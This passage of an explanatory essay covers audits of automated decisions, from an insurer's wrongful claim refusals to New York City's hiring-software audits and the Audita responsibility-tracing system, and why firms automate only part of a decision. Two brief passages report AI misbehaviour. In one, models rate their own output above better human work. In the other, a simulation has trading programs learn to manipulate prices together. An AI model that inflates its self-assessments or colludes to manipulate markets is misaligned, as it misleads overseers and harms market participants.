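| A decision process | How many claimants does the insurer wrongly refuse, and why? | A sample of finished claims, staff instructions, interviews, the provider's contract | Whether one particular refusal was right |
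| A single decision | Why did the insurer refuse this claim, and should it have paid? | The decision record, and the people and systems behind it | How often the same thing happens to others |

Suppose an auditor tests the scoring program on 1,000 old claims and requires it to get at least 95% of them right. Employees typed in the dates on these claims. If misread dates cause half of the program's usual 40 errors per 1,000 claims, it makes only 20 errors on this clean data and passes with 98%.

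A second auditor looks at the letters the insurer sends. Of the 86 refusals sent on an ordinary day, 26 (about 30%) are wrong, although the model has just passed its audit. Both auditors did their work properly, but neither could tell the claimant with the burst pipe whether that refusal was one of the 26.

### An audit before launch

Much current practice draws on a five-stage method for companies to audit their own AI before they launch it. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) proposed the method, and most of the team worked at Google. They borrowed from aerospace, medicine and finance, where companies have long had to document their work so that others can check it. They illustrated the method with two invented projects, a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile and a program that screens reports of child abuse.

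The first stage is scoping. The auditors ask what the system is for, whom it could harm and which principles the company has promised to follow, and they write an ethical review and a social impact assessment. At the insurer, this would be the time to ask how many honest claimants the company is prepared to refuse.

In mapping, auditors work out how the system's parts fit together and who is building it, and they interview those people. They also start a list of possible failures and their consequences, a standard tool in safety engineering. Raji and colleagues cite the safety researcher Nancy Leveson's point that several decisions can each be correct in their own context and still cause a failure together. The insurer's data team and head of claims made two such decisions, and interviews with both might have revealed how the decisions could combine to cause a failure.

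The auditors then collect artefacts, the documents the project should have produced. These include a model card, which describes what a model is for and how well it performs for different groups, and a datasheet, which describes where the data came from. The datasheet for the photo booth showed that 78% of the people in the training pictures were 45 or younger. If a document doesn't exist, the auditors can write it themselves or make the engineers write it.

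Auditors test the system by trying to make it fail, beginning with the most serious failures on their list. An auditor at the insurer, for example, would feed it smudged invoices. Auditors then rank each risk by how likely and how severe it is.

In the last stage, reflection, the auditors compare the results with the company's principles, agree a repair plan with the engineers and write a report. More varied training pictures might be enough to fix the photo booth, but the company might have to cancel the child abuse screening program, which is much easier to do before launch than after.

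Raji and colleagues admit that it is hard for auditors to stay objective about their own employer. They also leave open how large a difference in accuracy between groups is acceptable, and which systems need an audit. Since both example projects are invented, the paper doesn't show how many problems the method would find in a real product.

Lawmakers later began to require outside audits with published results, and researchers began to design audits of particular incidents.

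### New York City's audits of hiring software

In July 2023 New York City became the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021* defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor" that includes a test for disparate impact, meaning worse results for some groups than for others. Employers must commission an audit of each covered tool every year, publish a summary and tell applicants that they use the tool.

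The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio. If software advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. As a rule of thumb, American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 complies with it by publishing the number, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

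The law covers a tool only if the employer uses its output in one of three ways:

- The employer relies on the output alone.
- The employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including human judgement.

The law does not cover an employer whose recruiters give the software's score the same weight as the interview, so two companies can use identical software and only one of them may need an audit. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and the law provides no formal way to challenge that decision. An employer can remain exempt even if a recruiter follows the score every time, as long as the official procedure describes the score as one factor among several.

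In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to applicants. The students searched as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. They and the researchers found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. The other 373 employers without audit reports may not have broken the law. Some may not use the software it covers, some may have decided that it doesn't apply to them, and some may have posted a report where it was too hard to find. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer owed one. Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

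Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to publish the audit. This can be rational, because the fines for one continuing violation come to at most $547,500 a year, while a low ratio on the company's website could help applicants win much more in a lawsuit.

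In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find, 116 in all. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. Each audit contains many ratios, so this can be true even if most ratios are high. They also found that audits that followed the rules could still reveal little about how an employer treats its applicants.

One reason is that the rules let auditors pool data from several employers, so a company can publish an audit that contains little or no data about its own applicants. Another is that, for tools that give scores, auditors count how many people in each group score above the median, but an employer may interview only the top few. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1. But if the top 20 consist of 15 men and five women, an employer who interviews only those 20 has a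 ratio of 0.33, which the audit doesn't show. As with the insurer, the auditor examines the tool, but the harm comes from the cut-off.

Some audits used invented test data, in at least one case with scores from a random number generator. Missing data was much more common. In 83% of the audits, the auditors did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8 if all these applicants belonged to whichever group was being examined, an assumption they acknowledge is extreme. Under the milder assumption that these applicants resembled the others, the figure was 28%.

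### What public auditors found

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly by waiting for complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called the department's first two years of enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the comptroller's staff reviewed the published audits of 32 companies, they found at least 17 possible problems, whereas the department had reviewed the same 32 and found one. The staff also called the city's hotline with questions about hiring software, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. The department agreed to carry out most of the comptroller's recommendations.

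New York City also has trouble keeping track of its own AI. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) describes how the city relies on its agencies to report which tools they use, although a spokesman pointed out that the latest annual list was the longest so far.

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An audit of 9 algorithms used by the Dutch government* (2022) found that three of the nine algorithms met all the basic requirements. The other six exposed the government to risks such as bias, data leaks and poor control over how the algorithms performed.

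The Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations what AI they had. They reported 433 systems, including experiments and systems no longer in use, according to the court's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024). The organisations said they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of the systems, and only 5% of the systems were in the public register of algorithms. The organisations could not say whether 42 of the 120 systems in use met expectations, according to NL Times' *Government organizations use least 120 AI systems risks often unclear* (2024).

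These later figures are broader but weaker evidence, since they come from the organisations' own answers. The court also saw an incentive for organisations to classify their systems as low risk, presumably because high-risk systems carry more legal duties. An auditor who chooses systems from a self-reported list may never examine the one that most needs it.

### Reconstructing one refusal

An audit of a single decision works backwards from the outcome. In the burst pipe case, the investigator starts with the refusal letter of 21 July and finds the approval that triggered it, then the recommendation, the score of 87 and the date of 11 January. At each handoff, the investigator compares what one system sent with what the next received. This comparison would expose the missing confidence figure.

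The investigator then has to work out which events affected the decision. The usual way is to change one thing, say by correcting the cut-off from 80 to 90, leave the rest alone and ask whether the claimant would have got the money.

| One change | Result | Did it make a difference? |
|---|---|---|
| The intake software reads the date as 11 July | The score is low and the insurer pays | Yes |
| The cut-off is 90 | A score of 87 leads to payment | Yes |
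| The reviewer asks for the invoice and reads it carefully | The reviewer rejects the recommendation and the insurer pays | Yes |
| The payment system sends the letter a day later | The insurer refuses a day later | No |

The data team cannot excuse itself by blaming the reviewer, because a correct cut-off would have saved the claim whatever the reviewer did. The reviewer cannot simply blame the data team either, and an investigator who had to name one culprit would leave out someone who made just as much difference.

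Changing one thing at a time can also mislead. Suppose the intake software had misread the policy number as well as the date, so that the claim seemed to belong to a lapsed policy. Either mistake alone would have led to a refusal. Correcting only one would not change the outcome, so the test would wrongly suggest that neither mattered. The investigator has to correct both together to see their effect.

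### Audita

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) turns this kind of reasoning into a calculation. Du and Chen designed the system for teams of robots and AI agents, possibly under human supervisors, whose makers and owners will blame one another when something goes wrong.

Audita requires a tamper-evident log of messages. Each sender digitally signs their message, lists the earlier messages that prompted it and states what effect it should have. After an accident, Audita follows the links backwards and discards every command whose effect never reached the outcome. It then looks for the smallest sets of events that would have prevented the harm if they had gone differently. These events can include omissions, such as a stop command that nobody sent. Finally, it reruns the incident without each suspected cause and reports the cause only if the risk of harm falls.

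Each cause receives a degree of responsibility between 0 and 1:

degree = 1 / (events that must change together + events held fixed to reveal their effect)

For the insurer's cut-off, one change is enough and nothing else has to stay fixed artificially, so the degree is 1/(1 + 0) = 1. The reviewer's degree is also 1. In the version with two misreadings, both have to change, so each has a degree of 1/(2 + 0) = ½. The degrees don't have to add up to 1, so the insurer and its provider could not use them as shares to split a bill.

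Audita also checks each participant's conduct against a list of duties, because someone can contribute to an outcome without being at fault. If the insurer's instructions never required the reviewer to open invoices, the reviewer helped to cause the refusal but broke no duty. The findings therefore depend heavily on what the list contains. When Du and Chen changed only the standard of conduct and kept the facts of their incidents the same, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. An insurer could make its reviewers culpable for almost anything by writing "reviewers must read every invoice" into its rules while still allowing them 100 seconds per claim.

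#### How Du and Chen tested it

In one test, a team of language models worked on school mathematics problems. One model planned, three solved, one combined the answers and one checked the result. Du and Chen planted faults and scored each method by how far its verdict was from the true responsibility, so a perfect score was 0. The version of Audita that did not know the correct answers scored 0.159, while a language model that read the log and named a culprit scored 0.589. The best alternative to Audita scored 0.223 using a formula from game theory that divides credit among participants, and it did better than Audita when the team consisted of the weakest models. In at least 95% of the failures, a solver and the model that combined the answers had both made a difference.

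The other test used simulated accidents in a robot facility, with patterns taken from 42 public records of real accidents. Audita's results matched the true responsibility exactly. In 300 accidents that were nobody's fault, Audita never assigned responsibility to anyone, while the language models always did, even though "none" was an allowed answer.

These results are less impressive than they look, because the "true" responsibility follows the same theory of causes and duties that Audita uses. They show that the calculation works, but a court might divide the blame differently. Du and Chen intend the verdict only as an input to human and legal judgement. Audita also lost its advantage when nobody could rerun the incident. On 184 existing logs, a reduced version named the right agent 41% of the time, compared with 41% to 51% for language models.

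#### What it assumes

Audita's guarantees depend on three assumptions: someone can rerun every component exactly, all influence between participants passes through the recorded channel, and nobody steals a signing key. When Du and Chen broke the second assumption by moving 31% of the coordination outside the channel, Audita failed to trace some of the responsibility but did not assign it to innocent participants.

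A partly automated insurer would struggle with the first two, because a manager who tells reviewers in the corridor to hurry up leaves no signed message. The insurer can rerun version 4.2 of the scoring program, but it can't rerun a reviewer's decision. In the test with planted errors, reviewers caught only three of 30 misread dates, so an ordinary reviewer with the same screen would probably have approved this refusal too. The claim that an attentive reviewer would have stopped it depends on how much attention the insurer could reasonably expect, which a replay can't establish.

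Du and Chen also prove that a human auditor who has only the record cannot both clear everyone who followed the rules and catch everyone whose wrong output caused harm, because people can follow every rule and still make an honest mistake. Audita also needs an incident that happens at a particular moment, so it would not detect a process that slowly becomes unfair.

### Missing records

All of these audits depend on records, which the organisation under audit has often written itself. Brandes discusses work by Zhao and colleagues (2026) on when an outsider can check a claim such as "a person approves every external email". The parties must first agree on the exact policy, the period and cases it covers, which records will decide the matter, who writes those records, and what would count as a breach. An auditor can then find that the records support the claim, contradict it or leave it undecided.

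Suppose the insurer claims that a reviewer opened the invoice before every refusal in a given month. One refusal without an opened invoice would contradict the claim. But even if the insurer's log shows an opened invoice for each of its 1,892 refusals, the claim could still be false, because the insurer wrote the log and may have left some refusals out.

The auditor could check the log against an outside printing company's bill. If the bill shows 2,000 refusal letters for that month, 108 refusals are missing from the log. If it shows 1,892, the claim is much more believable, though the insurer might have sent other refusals by email.

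### Access, fees and the duty to act

Internal auditors can usually see everything but work for the company. Outside auditors are more independent but, as Raji and colleagues point out, they may see only what a system produces and not its data or inner workings. The difficulty is worse under New York's law because most employers rent their hiring software, and typically neither the employer nor its auditor can inspect the vendor's training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) explains that the city's rules also leave it largely to the auditor to decide how to get access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two auditors could therefore examine the same tool in quite different ways and both comply.

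Even when an auditor has no financial stake in the employer, the employer still chooses the auditor and pays the fee. An auditor who reports bad results may not get next year's contract. Wright and colleagues cite research on air pollution that found both companies and their outside auditors had produced false data. Gerchick and colleagues came across one auditor of hiring software who declared that tools had "passed", and found no published audit in which that auditor had failed one. The tools may have been good, or clients may not have published their failures. A regulator could remove much of this pressure by assigning auditors and paying them from a levy on all employers, though it would still have to make vendors give auditors access to their systems.

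Even an honest, well-informed audit changes nothing unless someone has to act on it. New York's law does not require an employer with a poor impact ratio to change its software. Raji and colleagues include a repair plan in their last stage, but the company's leaders decide whether to follow it. At the insurer, the process auditor's report should name the person who must respond, set a deadline and go to a forum that can impose consequences if nothing happens. The deadline should be short, because the insurer would wrongly refuse about 1,700 more people if the head of claims took three months to reply.

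## Why organisations automate only part of a decision

Many of the insurer's problems come from dividing each claim between software and people. If either handled the whole decision, fewer handoffs could go wrong. Yet most organisations that use AI seem to automate only part of a decision. Some of their reasons will weaken as AI improves, but others have little to do with how good the AI is.

### How far automation has gone

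Official statistics mostly count whether a company uses AI at all, which puts a company that summarises its emails with AI in the same category as one that lets AI refuse loans. In the EU, 20% of businesses with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, most commonly to analyse written language, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. In Germany, 37% of companies with at least ten employees and 73% of those with 250 or more used AI in 2026, according to Destatis' *Enterprises using artificial intelligence (AI) technologies, by employment size class*.

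A British survey comes closer to measuring how much companies let AI decide. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, a regulator, surveyed 196 financial firms for the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Of these, 105 answered detailed questions about AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out a series of actions. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 had deployed agents. A firm can appear in more than one row of the table below.

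| What the agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support a person's decision | 80% |
| Act within rules the firm has set | 46% |
| Act, but need a person's approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement | 2% |

The firms also treat some tasks as more sensitive than others. 34% expected agents to be sending automated messages to customers within the coming year, but no more than 9% expected them to be executing trades, initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI make trading decisions by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* report.

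The 2% figure is fragile because it represents about two firms and relies on self-reporting. It also counts firms rather than decisions, so a bank with one experimental agent counts the same as a bank with a thousand. The question asked about AI agents, so the figure would miss full automation by ordinary software, such as an insurer's system that pays every claim under €500 without human review.

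The regulators' previous survey, published in 2024, also produced a figure of 2%, but as a share of individual uses of AI. The Stack reports that 2% of those uses involved fully autonomous decisions, while 55% involved some automated decision-making. Because the two surveys measured different things, comparing them can't show whether autonomy has changed. In *An agentic bank?*, Alexander and Xiao (2026) advise treating banks' claims about AI adoption sceptically, because nobody has clearly defined the terms.

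These surveys suggest that British financial firms rarely let AI agents act alone. They don't show what share of decisions companies fully automate, in finance or elsewhere.

### A model of where people stay

The simplest explanation for partial automation is that companies give each step to whoever does it more cheaply. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, show why this explanation is incomplete. In their economic model, a piece of work consists of steps in a fixed order, and a company can complete each step in one of three ways:

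- A person does it by hand.
- AI does it, and a person checks the result.
- AI does it and passes the result straight to another AI step, with no check in between.

A run of consecutive AI steps is called a chain. A person checks only the result of the last step, and if the result is wrong, the AI starts the whole chain again. If a chain works half the time, the person will need two checks on average. The expected human time is therefore:

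time for the last check / (success probability of step 1 × step 2 × … × last step)

A longer chain is more likely to fail, so each finished result needs more checks. But it saves the time people would have spent on the steps inside it. Demirer and colleagues illustrate this trade-off with three steps, timed in arbitrary units.

| Step | By hand | One AI attempt, including the check | AI success rate | Expected time with AI | Cheaper on its own |
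|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 | Person |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 | Person |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 | AI |

If the company chooses the option that takes less of a person's time for each step separately, the total is 25 + 6 + 4.4, or 35.4 units of time. If it chains all three steps, the total is 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 units. Only about one attempt in four succeeds, but each attempt takes only 4 units.

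The AI is bad at step 2, and a person would do it in half the time the AI is expected to take. The company automates it anyway because it falls between two steps that the AI does well. If a person did step 2, someone would have to check the result of step 1 separately, which takes as long as doing step 1 by hand. Without step 1, the company would leave step 2 to a person, because that would take 10.4 units of time, while having the AI do steps 2 and 3 together would take 14.8.

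#### The same steps in a different order

The order of steps can also determine whether a company uses AI at all. Another of their examples has four steps. Two are hard for the AI and have the same figures as step 2 above. The other two are easier, and each takes 8 units by hand, or 6 per AI attempt with a 70% success rate. On its own, an easier step takes an average of 6 / 0.7, or about 8.6 units, with AI, which is slightly more than by hand.

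Suppose the two easier steps come one after the other. Chaining them costs 6 / (0.7 × 0.7), or 12.2, compared with 16 by hand, so the company automates half the steps and its total cost falls from 28 to 24.2. If easy and hard steps alternate, any chain of two or more steps includes a hard one and costs more than doing those steps by hand. The company then uses no AI, even though the four steps are the same as before.

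Someone who knew only that AI could help with half of the work would expect the same result in both companies. Demirer and colleagues use the term "fragmentation" for the scattering of steps that AI can help with.

#### Why better AI can make little difference for a while

Demirer and colleagues also vary the quality of the AI while keeping the work the same. In their example with one hard and one easy step, quality ranges from 0 to 1. The company uses no AI below 0.5, uses it for only the easy step between 0.5 and about 0.92, and chains both steps above that.

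Improving quality from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers the cost from 11 to 10.4. A further improvement half as large, to 0.95, lowers it to 7.4 because the company can take its employee off the hard step. Partial automation can therefore be the cheapest choice over a wide range of quality, and a company may keep it through several new versions of a model before changing suddenly.

Over a longer period, the company can also change which tasks each employee does. A job with more tasks requires more skills and so a higher wage, while dividing the tasks among more people adds handoffs, which take time. In one example with three tasks, three specialists would be cheapest if handoffs took no time. When handoff time is included, it is slightly cheaper for one person to do the first two tasks. AI can make both broad jobs and handoffs cheaper, so Demirer and colleagues don't predict whether jobs will become broader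 or narrower.

### How well the model fits real work

Demirer and colleagues tested three predictions of their model. They took about 18,000 tasks in more than 850 occupations from O\*NET, an American government database, and used records of conversations with the chatbot Claude to see which tasks people were doing with AI. O\*NET doesn't list tasks in the order people do them, so the researchers used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to order them.

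They also used 525 business processes, such as procurement, for which practitioners had written down the order of the steps. This catalogue doesn't record AI use, so the researchers had to match each step to the most similar O\*NET task. After matching, only 4% of the steps were marked as done by AI, compared with 13% in O\*NET.

| Prediction | Occupations (order from a language model) | Business processes (order from practitioners) |
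|---|---|---|
| AI steps come in runs | Average run of 1.45 steps, longer than in random orders | Average run of 1.16 steps, also longer than in random orders |
| AI is more likely to do a step if it does the neighbouring ones | Each neighbour adds 4 to 6 percentage points after controls for the kind of work | Too few comparable steps to test |
| Companies use AI less where suitable steps are scattered | No clear effect | Clear effect in the predicted direction |

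The first result is the best supported, because it appears in both sets of data. But the runs average only 1.45 steps, so most AI steps stand alone or in pairs. The third prediction matters most for partial automation, and it holds only in the data where the order of the steps is real but the AI labels come from another source. Demirer and colleagues think the generated orders may be too imprecise to show the effect. But they found similar results with ten other prompts, and their method largely recovered the correct order in processes where it was known.

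The tests show associations, so they can't establish that a step's neighbours cause a company to automate it. The researchers also counted a step as done by AI whether the person worked alongside the AI or handed the step over. The data can therefore show that AI use clusters, but not that people stop checking the steps in between, which is what saves time in the model.

#### What the model doesn't price

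The insurer's process looks very much like one of these chains, because the reviewer checks only the final recommendation. In the model, the missing checks on the invoice and the score count as time saved. The misread date reached the refusal letter because nobody checked the invoice.

In the model, the last check always reveals whether the chain has worked, but the insurer's reviewers, who couldn't see the dates, missed most of the planted date errors. The model also assumes that checking the end of a long chain takes no more time than checking a single step. Demirer and colleagues note that their reasoning still holds if each extra step adds a little checking time, as long as it adds less than the step would take on its own. But to verify a refusal, a reviewer would have to go back to the invoice, which would use up part of the saving.

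The company in the model minimises only the cost of human time. It pays nothing when an error gets through, and it never has to explain a result. If the insurer had someone check the 50 or so dates a day that its software reads with low confidence, at 20 seconds each, the work would take about 17 minutes a day. In the model, this check only adds to the company's costs unless it reduces the number of failed attempts. But it might also allow someone to explain a refusal to a claimant when otherwise nobody could.

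### How reliable the steps are

Whether longer chains save time depends on how often AI completes each step correctly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that in the company's own research, agents working without help completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring the training of new models but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

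If checking one of these tasks takes half an hour and 46% of attempts succeed, a person spends about 65 minutes on checks for each finished task, compared with two to four hours to do it by hand. Two tasks in a row need 130 minutes of checking if the person checks each one, but 142 minutes if they check only at the end, because both tasks succeed together only 21% of the time.

The company would save time by using AI and keeping a person to check the work between the two tasks. At 79% reliability, however, removing the middle check would save time, because one check at the end would take 48 minutes, compared with 76 for two checks. For two equally reliable steps with equally long checks, a single final check becomes faster once reliability exceeds 50%. This calculation favours AI because it treats each retry as independent, whereas an agent that fails a task once may fail it again for the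 same reason.

Demirer and colleagues also treat AI as free once a company has paid for a subscription, but OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. An insurer would need far less computing to handle a burst-pipe claim, but if the cost came close to that, hiring more reviewers would be cheaper.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, though two reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against the employee standard and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. A company that chose between them by benchmark could therefore misjudge how much of the model's work it would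 need to check.

The models also rated their own output above better work by people, which is a problem for any company that hopes to replace its reviewers with a second AI system. But research is harder to specify than a household claim, so the insurer could reasonably expect better results on routine files.

### Too few people who can check

AI can produce work much faster than people can check it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 software developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share the company later reversed didn't rise.

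This is good evidence that the share of noticeable errors need not rise when AI output does. But if the share stays the same while the number of changes doubles, the number of reversed changes doubles too. Unless the company adds reviewers, each reviewer also has twice as many changes to check. If the insurer took on 2,000 claims a day with the same four reviewers, each would have 50 seconds per claim instead of 100.

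Mistakes in software are also unusually easy to find and fix. Developers can run automatic tests and reverse a faulty change, and users complain when a program stops working. In insurance, by contrast, many wrongly refused claimants never appeal, so an insurer could double its errors without its reversal rate changing.

Bara (2026) describes a paradox in *HAIF*, a proposed method for managing teams of people and AI. Organisations adopt AI to save their most skilled people time, but checking the AI's work requires the same skills. Polished output also tends to get less scrutiny than it needs. People who only check may lose the ability to do the work themselves, as researchers have observed in aviation. Bara hasn't tested the method in real teams, so this is an argument about what companies should expect.

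Companies report a shortage of expertise. When Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, asked businesses that had considered AI why they weren't using it, 70% named a lack of relevant expertise and only 18% said AI wasn't useful to them, according to the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry's *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*. These companies may have lacked people to install AI as much as people to check it. They are also a small group, since the Chamber puts the share of businesses that had ever considered AI at 11.1%, which must exclude the 20% that already use it.

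In February 2026, British financial firms that use AI told the Bank of England that their usual ways of checking it were under strain as it spread into core processes (Jakubowski, 2026, *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales*). An organisation short of capable reviewers could stop expanding its use of AI, or keep expanding and let the reviews become a formality.

### Facts that no rule supplies

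Some decisions depend on a fact that nobody thought to ask for. Suppose the insurer's policy doesn't cover pipes that freeze in an unheated home. A claimant's heating was off in January, so the software recommends refusal. An experienced claims handler would ask why and learn that a storm had cut the power to the whole street.

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, argue that companies usually give AI only the written procedure, while their staff also use what they have learned about its exceptions. They separate two problems that people often treat as a single lack of judgement. If a power cut justifies an exception, for example, the software may lack that rule because nobody wrote it down, or it may have the rule but no information about whether a power cut occurred.

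The difference is useful because the missing information suggests what a person should do. Li and Zhao object to instructions such as "complex cases go to a human", which leave staff to guess which cases are complex and what the human should add. In the frozen pipe example, the insurer could set the software to pass a claim to a reviewer whenever the reason for the lack of heating is unknown. A reviewer with that specific question to answer is much more likely to check the claim properly than one given only a score and a button.

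Their evidence comes mainly from earlier studies of how people work. In one hospital study they cite, several AI tools with impressive test results disappointed the organisation until managers recognised how much its experts knew that the tests didn't capture. This supports the idea that written knowledge is incomplete, but it doesn't show how many decisions depend on the missing part. That may be only a few of the decisions about burst pipes, but it is probably most of those about child protection.

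### Old systems and scattered data

Sometimes a person remains in a process only because two computer systems can't exchange information. An insurer might keep its policies on an old system that the new software can't read, so an employee copies each start date by hand.

One such step can raise the total cost by much more than the time it takes. Step 2 in the three-step example takes 6 units, but if a person had to do it, the chain would break and the cost would go back up from 15.6 to 35.4, so the company would lose a saving of about 20 units.

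There is less evidence that old, hard-to-connect software limits automation than its frequent mention in business suggests. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* found that 39% of traditional financial institutions relied on their own computers or local cloud systems, compared with 23% of newer technology-based firms. Software run in-house isn't necessarily old or hard to connect, so this difference is only weak evidence of the barrier.

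Buying a system from outside raises other difficulties. In the British survey, 40% of firms named information security and resilience as major constraints on using other companies' AI, and 34% named limited transparency, DIGIT reports. Only 24% said they understood such systems in depth, while 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances, according to 凤凰网. A bank that relies on those assurances has good reason to keep a person between the supplier's system and its customers, although that person may not understand the system either.

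### Responsibility that a company can't hand over

A company may keep part of a decision even when AI could do the work reliably, because the company can't pass on the responsibility. *Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) sets out a theory of when this happens, based on how much it costs to verify a result and whether someone else can take responsibility for it.

The insurer can buy a service that reads dates, since an employee can check a date in seconds and the supplier can promise to pay for mistakes. But the insurer's contract is with the claimant, so the insurer must defend the refusal of a claim whichever company's software recommended it. Hydari and Muzaffar predict that an organisation will keep control of a task if the result takes a lot of work to check or if responsibility for it is hard to transfer. If only part of a task meets either condition, they expect the organisation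 to divide the task. For instance, a law firm might let outside AI draft a legal document but keep control of what it files.

An auditor can't sell a conclusion that has no supporting documents, because clients and regulators have no use for it. This explains why evidence and review routines have commercial value, and it would explain why partial automation might outlast the technical reasons for it.

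Hydari and Muzaffar illustrate their theory with examples from fields such as auditing, law and medicine, but the examples don't test it. The theory also explains less than it seems to, because an insurer can remain fully responsible for refusals that no employee has seen, just as it is for the letters its payment system prints. The company's responsibility is therefore not in itself a reason to have a person approve every claim.

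Organisations have to keep a person involved in a decision only where a rule requires it, as California's law on denying medical care does. A state can relax such rules, as Utah did for its prescription pilots.

### Staff and professional rules

Employees can slow automation down, sometimes for good reasons. For example, a reviewer who has seen software misread smudged dates is right to distrust it. Professional guidance can require similar caution. Hydari and Muzaffar cite the American Bar Association, which expects lawyers who use generative AI to supervise it and verify its output appropriately.

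*Responsible AI Governance in the Public Sector* (Gagua, van der Voort and colleagues, 2025) reviews 21 studies of how public bodies try to use AI responsibly. Across 75 measures, such as training courses and ethics boards, the researchers most often attributed the results to staff skills, and second most often to how clearly the organisation had defined roles. Internal measures often left accountability gaps because they eroded professionals' discretion or gave people roles that didn't fit together.

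Training improved some employees' understanding of AI output, but in other cases it made staff rely on AI more and weakened their oversight. In one Spanish study, staff remained sceptical. Nine of the review's 21 studies came from Scandinavia. The review counts how often a theme appears, so it can't show how much automation staff resistance has prevented.

Li and Zhao describe a quieter form of resistance, in which employees withhold what they know. To automate a decision well, a company needs its staff to explain where the rules fail, and the best examples are often their own mistakes. If the company stores those mistakes permanently under their names, employees have a strong reason not to share them. A claims handler may also suspect that the company wants the information to replace them. The software then contains the official procedure without the exceptions and makes mistakes that staff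 find obvious, which confirms their view that it can't do the job.

### Fear of liability

In the Eurostat survey reported by BCCI, 54% of businesses that had considered AI but weren't using it cited unclear legal consequences as a reason, and 53% cited data protection concerns. These are reasons for not using AI at all. Similar worries probably also lead companies to automate only part of a process and stop before steps such as payments and decisions about customers, but the survey didn't cover that.

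The British figures fit this explanation. Firms are much more willing to let agents write to customers than to let them move money. But a wrong payment is also harder to undo than a badly worded message, so a firm that cared only about reliability might make the same choice. The survey data can't be used to distinguish between the two motives.

Keeping a human reviewer offers less legal protection than managers may hope, as Cigna found when a judge let part of its patients' lawsuit go ahead. But a reviewer gives the organisation somebody to blame, which might appeal to managers even when it doesn't reduce what the company has to pay.

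Financial regulators also worry that if many trading programs react to the same signals, they may buy and sell together and make prices swing more widely, a problem no single company can resolve. 凤凰网 describes a simulation from the Wharton business school in which AI programs that never communicated gradually came to manipulate prices just by responding to one another's trades, though each program could be working exactly as its owner intended.

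### What better models would change

Better models should remove some of these barriers and barely touch others.

| Barrier | What a better model would change | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable steps | Longer chains would save time | Rare errors that nobody sees |
| Too few capable reviewers | Fewer errors to find in each batch | Larger batches, and reviewers with less practice |
| Missing facts | The software could recognise more exceptions and ask about them | Somebody still has to know the answer |
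| Old systems | An AI agent might use the old system's screens as an employee does | Access rights, security and records nobody kept |
| Responsibility and sign-off | Very little directly, though good results might persuade lawmakers | Laws and contracts that name who must answer |
| Staff resistance | Weaker objections based on errors | Loss of discretion, and fear of sharing mistakes |
| Liability | Fewer harms to pay for | Unclear law, and harm from many systems acting alike |

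Of the barriers to automation, unreliability is shrinking fastest. In seven months, OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on tasks of two to four hours. If Demirer and colleagues' model is right, companies may change very little at first in response to such progress, then reorganise several steps at once.

AI agents could also create a new problem for companies that use them to get around old systems. Hydari and Muzaffar point out that employees can now write a decision rule, such as when to refer a claim to a manager, into an agent's instructions in ordinary language. A company's official systems usually record who owns a rule and when it changed, but an instruction typed into an agent may have no owner, history or tests, and may contradict official policy. Hydari and Muzaffar call the work of finding and repairing such rules later "rule debt". If the insurer used an agent to replace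 the employee who copied out start dates, it might no longer know which rules were deciding its claims.

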